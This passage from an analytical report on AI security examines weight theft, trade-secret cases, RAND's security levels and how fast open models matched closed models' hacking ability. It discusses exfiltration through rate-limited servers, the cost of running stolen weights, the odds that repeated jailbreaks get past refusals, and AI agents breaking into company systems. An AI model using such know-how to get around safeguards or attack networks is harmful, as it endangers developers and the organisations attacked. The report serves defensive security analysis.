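xAI then sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of targeting employees who knew xAI's code and its methods for building data centres quickly (Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) quotes the complaint). Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the former employees used stolen secrets once they worked there, as Claims Journal reports. She dismissed a revised version for good in June, ruling that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

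The ruling clears OpenAI of xAI's claims as xAI stated them, but it doesn't settle what Li took. Even a stronger complaint would have been hard to prove. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains that nobody can tell from a finished model whether a particular piece of stolen code contributed to a particular ability. The accuser would need deep access to the rival's training data, systems and development history, which it can get only if the case continues long enough.

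Competition plays a part when engineers move between rivals for large salaries, and they can legally take what they know with them. An engineer who remembers that a training method failed can save a new employer months of work without copying a file. Such moves probably spread more know-how than theft does, but they leave even less evidence. Not every trade-secret suit involving an AI developer is about models. Apple's 2026 case against OpenAI, covered in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage* (Forlini, 2026), concerns hardware.

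### Break-ins and a listening device

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. OpenAI's executives told staff and the board that April but did not tell the public. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024. It reported that the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no customer information, and that they did not inform the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, neither a competitor nor a state was responsible, but the public has only the company's judgement as evidence. No misuse is known to have followed.

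Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia, of hiding a listening device in October 2026 behind a television in a conference room that executives used. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative. The FBI arrested him days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. Al-Monitor's *Saudi employee arrested for allegedly bugging OpenAI office* (2026) reports that it was unclear what, if anything, the device had recorded. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights or source code.

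No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, the motive may have been competition between countries rather than companies. Someone with access to a conference room could also learn secrets that no file contains, such as which research direction the company has decided to abandon.

Later that month Cathedral, a security start-up a few months old, disclosed that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary details and Slack messages, according to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic replied that Cathedral had spent days trying to break Anthropic's own software, given up, and got in through another company's business software instead. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic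 also said that source code and model weights were not affected, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026).

Cathedral's account probably makes the break-in sound as impressive as possible, since breaking into a famous company is good advertising for what it sells. Anthropic had an incentive to play it down. But both agree that outsiders got in and that the weak point was a supplier's product, as in the Mythos Preview case. A spy could use salary data and Slack messages to pick an employee to bribe or to write a convincing fake message from a colleague.

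### Why a thin record is weak evidence of safety

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a victim has to notice the copying to detect the theft. Google missed Ding's uploads for over a year and a half. In the Mythos case, Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests that it learned of the intruders from outside the company.

A company that notices a theft may keep quiet, because admitting it would embarrass the company, worry its customers and draw regulators' attention. Laws that require companies to announce data breaches mostly concern personal information, so a developer could lose technical secrets without having to tell its customers. A government that learns of a theft through its own spying may also say nothing, to protect its source.

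How much the silence counts for depends on the kind of theft. Suppose there have been *n* thefts and each has a probability *d* of becoming public. If discoveries are independent, the chance that nobody outside has heard of any is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If spies have stolen weights three times and each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public is 0.9³ ≈ 73%. Someone who started out thinking that three thefts and no thefts were equally likely, and has heard of none, should therefore raise the probability of no thefts only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.73) ≈ 58%. Leaks are much easier to notice when someone posts the weights on a public site. If each such leak had a 90% chance of being noticed, all three would go unnoticed only once in a thousand times, so a person who started with the same even odds and had heard of none should be almost certain that they have not happened.

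The record is therefore good evidence that nobody has posted a leading closed model's weights for general use, but a state could have them without this appearing in the record. The record is least informative about the past year, since the public learned of Ding's theft 22 months after it began and of the OpenAI intrusion at least 15 months after it happened.

Documented cases are also a poor guide to motives. Enthusiasts get noticed because they give the files away, while a company that stole a rival's weights to gain an advantage would have good reason to hide them. No competitor has been caught with stolen weights, but that is weak evidence about how often competitors try to steal them.

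Judging from the distillation campaigns that American companies reported, the Chinese developers probably didn't have the weights of the American models they were querying. With the weights, they could have produced all the answers and reasoning they wanted on their own machines. This evidence is indirect, and an intelligence service could still have the weights and be keeping them from its own country's companies.

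## Judging whether a developer can keep its weights from being stolen

Thefts can stay hidden for years, so the absence of a known theft doesn't show that a developer's weights are safe. An outsider has to examine the developer's defences. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), provides a scale for rating these defences, based on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies.

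### Matching defences to attackers

RAND sorts attackers into five classes according to the people, time and money they can put into a single operation. Each security level is the protection needed to stop attackers in the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
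| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders are in the third class although they have far less money, because they start with access.

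RAND then lists 38 types of attack in nine groups:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- undermining the access controls
- getting around the access controls
- attacks specific to AI, which include distillation
- reaching protected data or networks by unusual means, such as eavesdropping
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
- recruiting or pressuring people

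The experts scored 38 types of attack from 1 to 5 for how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with them in one operation against an average technology company. A defence belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it stops. Eight types scored 1 for the first three classes of attacker and higher for states. A company could therefore be well protected against criminals and have no defence against those eight.

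An assessor places a developer on the scale by checking which security measures it has. The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, so excellent encryption is little help if a thief can bribe someone at a supplier. Each score also describes security against a single operation, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year. A defence that stops 98% of attacks has about a one in three chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts.

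The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer's claim to have reached SL2 is therefore easier to interpret than a claim to have reached SL4.

### What levels 3, 4 and 5 require

At SL3 the developer has to treat its own employees as possible thieves. It keeps the weights on dedicated machines under central control, and staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team that knows the system's design tries to break in and tests what an insider could do.

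SL4 assumes that attackers know of software flaws nobody else has found, so its most important protections are in hardware. The developer isolates the storage, uses physical devices to limit how fast data can leave, and uses confidential computing, in which the chip protects the weights even while using them. RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing but judged it not ready for production in mid-2024.

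A rough calculation shows why an output limit could help. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1 terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection can carry in a little over two hours. But a server that produces 2,000 tokens of text a second, at about 4 bytes per token, needs to send only 8 kilobytes a second. If hardware enforced that limit, the weights would take

10¹² / 8,000 = 125 million seconds ≈ 4 years

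to leave through that server. A thief who controlled 1,000 such servers could get the file out in about 35 hours by blocking all the customers' answers, or in about five months by using 1% of the output. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and cheap to live with, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies used to serve customers. Everyone who goes near the weights is supervised, and the developer builds critical hardware and software itself or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight.

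RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It expected some of the work to take years. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) therefore starts with what a developer has to plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware purchases. A company that starts work on SL5 only once it has a dangerous model will be too late to protect that model.

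### Ideas are harder to guard than files

Securing the weights doesn't protect the methods that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. These exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. An important idea may also be very short. Experts consulted for the paper pointed out that someone could give away the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a conversation at a party.

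The list of attack types grows to 44. The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal things by accident. They thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments so that no single person can take all of it. At the top of the scale, the restrictions on staff become oppressive. Level 4 for insights includes reporting personal relationships and strict rules on foreign travel, and level 5 forbids remote work and may require researchers to live on site.

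Stolen insights and stolen weights help different thieves. Weights give anyone with suitable hardware a finished model. Insights are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to train one, but that developer can use them again in every later model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, so a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs

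2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times

as much computing. By the conversion used earlier for distillation, closing that gap would bring its model forward by roughly 5 to 9 months if computing were the only thing holding it back. A real follower would gain less, since it will have discovered some of the same methods itself.

### Where haste works against security

RAND's experts disagreed most about measures that reduce productivity. Some insisted that a developer can't secure its weights unless it cuts the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impossible. Better software for working with the weights would ease the conflict between security and productivity, because most researchers need to run experiments on a model but never need to copy the file. But building that software takes engineers whom a developer in a race could otherwise assign to its next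 product.

Winning customers can also make the weights harder to protect. A developer can widen access without making more copies of the weights by letting partners use the model through a service, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But to serve many more customers, it has to load the weights onto more servers, often in other companies' data centres. If it installs the weights on a customer's own machines, it also has to trust that customer's security.

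Isolation also slows research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities a developer could build now, with proven technology, to run its models. They have limited connections and fixed software, and few people may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials. They would be much less suitable for a company that replaces its leading model every couple of months.

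Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights, which are expensive to produce and would be valuable to a rival. But a developer pays the whole cost of security and suffers only part of the damage from a theft. If a criminal gang uses stolen weights to attack hospitals, most of the loss falls on people who never bought anything from the developer. A former member of Anthropic's security team argues in *ai companies are not on track to secure model weights* that this sort of incentive problem is one reason weights are so hard to secure.

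### How far developers have got

Developers rarely say which RAND level they have reached. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4, but she stressed that this was her own estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that the best current practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5. If both are right, a determined state could probably steal the weights of most leading models, and a well-funded criminal gang might manage it at the weaker companies.

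When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter internal standard called ASL-3, it gave more detail about its security than most developers do. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval and limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. Shortly before the release, it amended its Responsible Scaling Policy so that ASL-3 no longer covered insiders who had lasting access to those systems or could request it. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a developer could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3. Outsiders know about the change because Anthropic published it. Anthropic has since revised the policy many times, so anyone relying on a company's own standard needs to check which version applies.

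Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework used RAND's security levels. It recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. The recommendations were for the whole industry, and Google wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

That condition makes some sense, because thieves, like distillers, can target the least protected of several equally capable models. The argument for waiting is weakest when only one developer has a dangerous capability.

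### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic chose on its own to delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company had required a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models "than we had at that time". Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

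Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

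The low figure is partly good news for security. If it is about right, Anthropic gained six weeks to protect its weights and lost a few days' progress, which suggests that some security work delays a company much less than it might fear in a race. There is also less to steal while the better model doesn't exist. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that slowing American developers in general would leave Chinese companies with worse models and algorithms to take.

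Six weeks is still much shorter than the years that parts of SL5 need. Anthropic can use the time to fix known weaknesses, but the delay alone doesn't protect the models it has already trained. Outsiders also can't tell how much the company gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished a round of training and needed its chips for the next stage anyway. Another replied that using such a public promise as cover would probably provoke a whistleblower.

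Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can also improve safety. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This should work best for practices that candidates can see. Weight security is mostly secret, so weak security can look much like strong security to a candidate. Amodei also proposes that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access, which would make the difference easier to see.

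### What a thief could do with the file

Running a stolen model takes much less than training one. RAND lists two requirements: computing power and the model's architecture, which a thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. A model with *N* weights stored at *b* bits each takes up

*N* × *b* / 8 bytes.

The table applies this to a trillion weights. It assumes chips with 141 gigabytes of memory, like Nvidia's H200, that rent for $3 an hour each.

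| Bits per weight | Size of the file | Chips needed | Rent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 16 | $420,000 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 8 | $210,000 |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 4 | $105,000 |

Eight chips fit in one standard server. Developers keep the size of their closed models secret, and a model with five trillion weights would need about five times as much hardware.

A hobbyist couldn't run the model at home, because a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory would hold only about a twentieth of even the smallest version. But RAND's third class of attacker, with $1 million to spend on one operation, could rent the eight-chip server for more than four years. Many companies already run open models of this size. Any of them, an intelligence agency, or a competent criminal gang with a rented server could have the stolen one running within days.

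Thieves running a stolen model on one server could do only a limited amount with it. At 2,000 tokens a second, the server would produce about 170 million tokens a day. The UK AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at attacking its simulated corporate network, though much of that was probably text the model reread. One server is therefore enough for a few ambitious attacks at a time. Attacking thousands of organisations at once would take many more servers, and renting them would attract attention.

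### Why a state might keep it secret

An intelligence agency that steals weights has good reasons to tell nobody. Publishing the weights would alert the developer, which would look for the way in and close it, costing the agency its chance at the next model. Publishing would also give the same capability to the agency's rivals and to criminals who might attack its own country. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

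Using the weights also carries some risk of discovery. If the agency passed them to a domestic company, that company could distil the stolen model using its full output probabilities and release its own model sooner. But every additional engineer who knew about the weights could reveal the theft. A government might accept that risk if it badly wanted its companies to catch up. It might even publish the weights to destroy a foreign company's profits, though that would give up its own advantage.

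Intelligence agencies can also lose their secrets. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a hacking tool that the NSA had kept secret for years. Within about a month other attackers had built it into the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. Microsoft had issued a fix two months before the outbreak, but many organisations had not installed it. There would be no equivalent fix for leaked weights, and software makers could only patch the flaws that people used the model to find.

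## Working out the window: from Claude Mythos to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anthropic never published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, and no theft of them has come to light. But about seven months after Anthropic announced it, anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability, built by the Chinese company Moonshot. Based on dates that are mostly public, defenders had between 18 and 211 days, depending on what counts as the capability and whether the safeguards on closed models work.

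### What Anthropic restricted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and did not expect to put it on general sale, according to Tarre's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (2026). Under Project Glasswing, the launch partners used the model in their own security work, and more than 40 other organisations could use it to scan their own software and open-source code. The partners included makers of cloud services, chips, network equipment and security software, so a single fix could protect many customers. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of the roughly 50 initial organisations if shared equally, and $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Partners reached the model through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, as Notebookcheck reports, so they didn't need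 their own copy of the weights. In June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level short tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers there before reaching the industrial part.

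### How long one company had it

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. The difference between two successes and three is far too small to mean anything. The terms of access were very different, though. On 30 April, the day AISI published the result, Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. An independent tester, raesene (2026), in *Pentest Tests*, had added it to a public log of hacking trials on 25 April. So the capability stayed with Anthropic for at most

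25 April − 7 April = 18 days.

However, AISI's first test probably understated the capability of the model Anthropic's partners had. Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early one close to GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that went to the partners. In May, AISI published results for a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Six successes on The Last Ones against GPT-5.5's two is still weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large in Anthropic's favour about 8% of the time.

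The gap is clearer on Epoch's wider set of hacking benchmarks, where the partners' version is about 7 months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 only 2 to 3 months ahead. Most of those benchmarks test exploit-building. OpenAI therefore took at most 18 days to sell a model that could sometimes take over a weakly defended network, but longer to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

### What Kimi K3 could do in July

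Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, examined it together in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
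|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Full exploits, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Completed runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best |

ExploitBench gives partial credit, so a model can score 32% without building a complete exploit. The benchmark divides each attack into 16 milestones, the last of which is running the attacker's own code on the target. K3 reached about five milestones on average but never reached the last one.

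The American models in this table were stronger than Mythos Preview, the model that opened the window. CAISI had earlier scored Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, so K3 was about 25 points behind the April level and 44 behind the July level. The smaller gap is the relevant one for a defender who wants to know when the April capability became public.

K3 was closer on the simulated network. It averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 161 days (5.3 months) earlier. But K3 also completed the whole attack once, which Opus 4.6 had not. The two agencies concluded, in nearly the same words AISI had used about Mythos Preview in April, that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. The security firm Irregular got a compatible result on its own multi-stage scenarios. According to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, K3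 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2 did. At the end of 2025, every model that Irregular knew of had scored zero on those scenarios.

If one success in ten is enough, the window for attacking weakly defended networks closed when K3's weights came out:

27 July − 7 April = 111 days ≈ 3.6 months.

One success in ten attempts is a low threshold, and K3 could have met it with a single lucky run. The gap between K3's result and the 3 in 10 that AISI first recorded for Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance. The gap between K3's result and the 6 in 10 for the version that the partners had is probably real, since equally capable models would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time. An attacker may not mind the lower success rate much, because someone with a list of a hundred poorly protected companies can accept a tool that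 fails at ninety of them.

Before K3's weights came out, Clark argued in *Import AI 465* that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies that control access to their models, and that publishing K3 would completely change this. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of those companies. The July tests support the narrower claim that publishing K3 put one part of the April capability beyond anybody's control but did little to spread the ability to build exploits.

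### Counting from April and from June

Moonshot's next model closed most of the remaining gap. On 8 December AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June. AISI dates K3.1 Pro's weights to November, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* had promised them by the 4th. Taking that date,

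4 November − 7 April = 211 days ≈ 6.9 months,

4 November − 9 June = 148 days ≈ 4.9 months.

The two answers differ by 63 days because that is the time between Anthropic's two models. Counting from June gives the time open models took to reach the level of a particular closed one, because AISI matched K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5. The result falls within the range of 4 to 7 months that AISI had measured in July.

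The count from April is closer to what a defender needs, since the window starts when a capability first appears. Mythos 5 was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so an open model equal to Mythos 5 should be able to do nearly everything Mythos Preview could. But 211 days is an upper limit, because AISI did not find the date on which an open model first equalled Mythos Preview, and some model may have done so before November. Researchers at Anthropic argued in September that GLM-5.3 already built exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Barry put the same model 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on Epoch's index, which suggests it had not caught up completely.

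The starting date is also debatable. Anthropic had the model before it told anyone, and if training ended in mid-February, as one published estimate assumes, the capability existed for about 262 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Outside defenders couldn't use the first 51 of those days. A company that wasn't a Glasswing partner had only about 193 days, because it couldn't start working with a roughly comparable model until GPT-5.5 went on sale.

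Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights sooner than the forecasts suggested. On 2 June, Anthropic had predicted that many other developers would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. The weights came out 155 days later, just over five months. One early release doesn't refute a prediction about many developers, but a defender who had planned on six months would have run out of time. A defender who had extrapolated from the average lag would have been further off, expecting about a year.

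### If the safeguards on closed models don't count

All the longer estimates of the window assume that GPT-5.5 did not close it in April, although anyone could pay to use the model. That assumption holds only if OpenAI's safeguards stopped people from using the model's hacking ability to do harm. If the safeguards were ineffective, the window closed after 18 days and Moonshot's releases did not affect its length.

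OpenAI has published figures for two later models. In its own tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of forbidden requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI. Suppose an attacker tries five jailbreaks that succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.59⁵ ≈ 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol,

1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 36% for GPT-6 Astra.

GPT-5.5 is older than both, so its refusals were probably no better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But getting one forbidden answer is much easier than keeping the model cooperating through a 32-step attack. Each failed attempt also gives OpenAI a chance to notice the account and ban it. Someone running K3.1 Pro on a rented server can try as often as they like.

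The safeguards therefore probably worked against most criminals but failed against some patient specialists. A company worried about ordinary ransomware gangs can reasonably measure its window from April to an open release. A bank or power company expecting skilled, well-funded attackers should assume it had a few weeks.

| What counts as the capability | Start | End | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes taking over a weakly defended network, if closed models' safeguards fail | 7 April | GPT-5.5 on sale, by 25 April | 18 days at most |
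| The same, if those safeguards work | 7 April | Kimi K3's weights, due 27 July | 111 days |
| Matching Mythos 5 on better-defended ranges | 9 June | K3.1 Pro's weights, due 4 November | 148 days |
| Matching Mythos Preview in full | 7 April | K3.1 Pro's weights, due 4 November | 211 days at most |

The last row is the least certain, because AISI's December result concerns simulated networks. The evidence that K3.1 Pro can also write exploits comes from Moonshot. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's test, in which the model receives a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to run its own code on the target with the usual protections switched on. K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of these tasks within three attempts. K3 solved a third of them but built no complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, so Moonshot's test must be easier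 in some way. The 81% therefore doesn't show that K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

### The frontier in November

By the time K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the best closed models could do considerably more. AISI had spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path for the model to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI also says that neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed its hardest range, which is presumably Zero Energy.

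Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to withstand AI models for much longer. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

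Closed models moved this far ahead partly because seven months is a long time at the current pace. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Over a window of 6.9 months, that makes

2^(6.9/4.7) ≈ 2.8 times,

and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. So when the window on the April capability closed, defenders who paid for the best closed models had better tools than attackers who relied on open ones.

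Another window had already opened in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. If open models take between 148 and 211 days to match it, a model that can break into a well-secured network will be available to download between late January and the end of April 2027. This forecast relies on only one past case, and it would be wrong if Zero Energy needs skills that are harder to reproduce.

### Reasons for doubt

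The simulated networks, which have no live defenders, are easier targets than most real ones. This matters a great deal for judging whether Mythos Preview or K3 could rob a well-run company, but less for estimating the length of the window, because the open and closed models had the same advantage. The comparison would be unfair only if one model were much more likely to set off alarms than the other, and the tests couldn't show this because the simulated networks had no alarms.

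The token limit is more likely to bias the result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped each run of The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that point. A model that uses more tokens per step will hit the limit sooner, however capable it is, and a real attacker could pay for more. AISI also did not tune its July setup to open models, which biases the result in the same direction. If K3 would have finished several more runs with a larger token budget, it was closer to the partners' version of Mythos Preview than the scores suggest, and 111 days is a better estimate than 211.

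K3's average of 17 steps, by contrast, overstates how much of the task it completed. TechInformed notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model halfway through the list has done less than half the work. The testers could also run only a few evaluations on K3 because of how it was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark, ExploitBench.

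Some security experts doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) judged both GPT-5.5 and a smaller, cheaper model to be just as good, though the smaller model needed more help from its user. The start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it reported one minor flaw and four false alarms. Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

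Epoch AI considered these objections separately for finding flaws and for exploiting them. The sceptics have a good case on finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing also paid for far more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. AISLE's result doesn't settle the question either, because recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines. Epoch found a large improvement in building exploits, which the sceptics' examples don't address.

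If the sceptics are right about finding flaws, there was hardly any window for that skill, because attackers could already download models that had it. The figures in the table apply to building exploits and carrying out long attacks.

### How Moonshot closed it

Anthropic has not published the weights of Mythos Preview, and nobody else has posted them, so publication by the original developer (*R*) and leaks (*L*) played no part. The Discord group that gained access on the first day was using a service that Anthropic could block them from. Every calculation of the window that ends with an open release therefore uses *F*, the arrival of a follower's model, as its end point.

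For K3.1 Pro, *F* divides into the time Moonshot took to have a model ready and the time it then held back the weights. It began selling access on 24 October, so

*F* = 200 + 11 = 211 days.

Moonshot's restraint accounts for at most 11 days, or about 5% of the total. Even those days may not count, because K3's safeguards had not stopped the government testers from using it to develop exploits. If K3.1 Pro's paid service was equally permissive, people could misuse the model from the day it went on sale.

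The evidence for Moonshot's own work is fairly good. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training by trial and reward, across hundreds of subjects. Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting flaws as this training increased, and it traced the skill to security material in the training text and security tasks among the exercises. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, which is hard to reconcile with those security tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI also sees hacking skill as largely a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. However, the account of K3.1 Pro's training comes from Moonshot, which has a reason to stress its own efforts because American officials accuse it of copying.

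Distillation probably helped with general skills, but the case that it supplied the hacking ability is weak. Outsiders could not buy Mythos Preview's answers, so they had to copy other models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Fable 5 was back on sale from the start of July, nearly four months before K3.1 Pro, which left enough time to collect answers and train on them. But if Anthropic's filters explain why K3 was so poor at exploits, K3.1 Pro's large improvement in that skill more likely came from Moonshot's own training. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this, because nobody has published a version trained without American models' answers.

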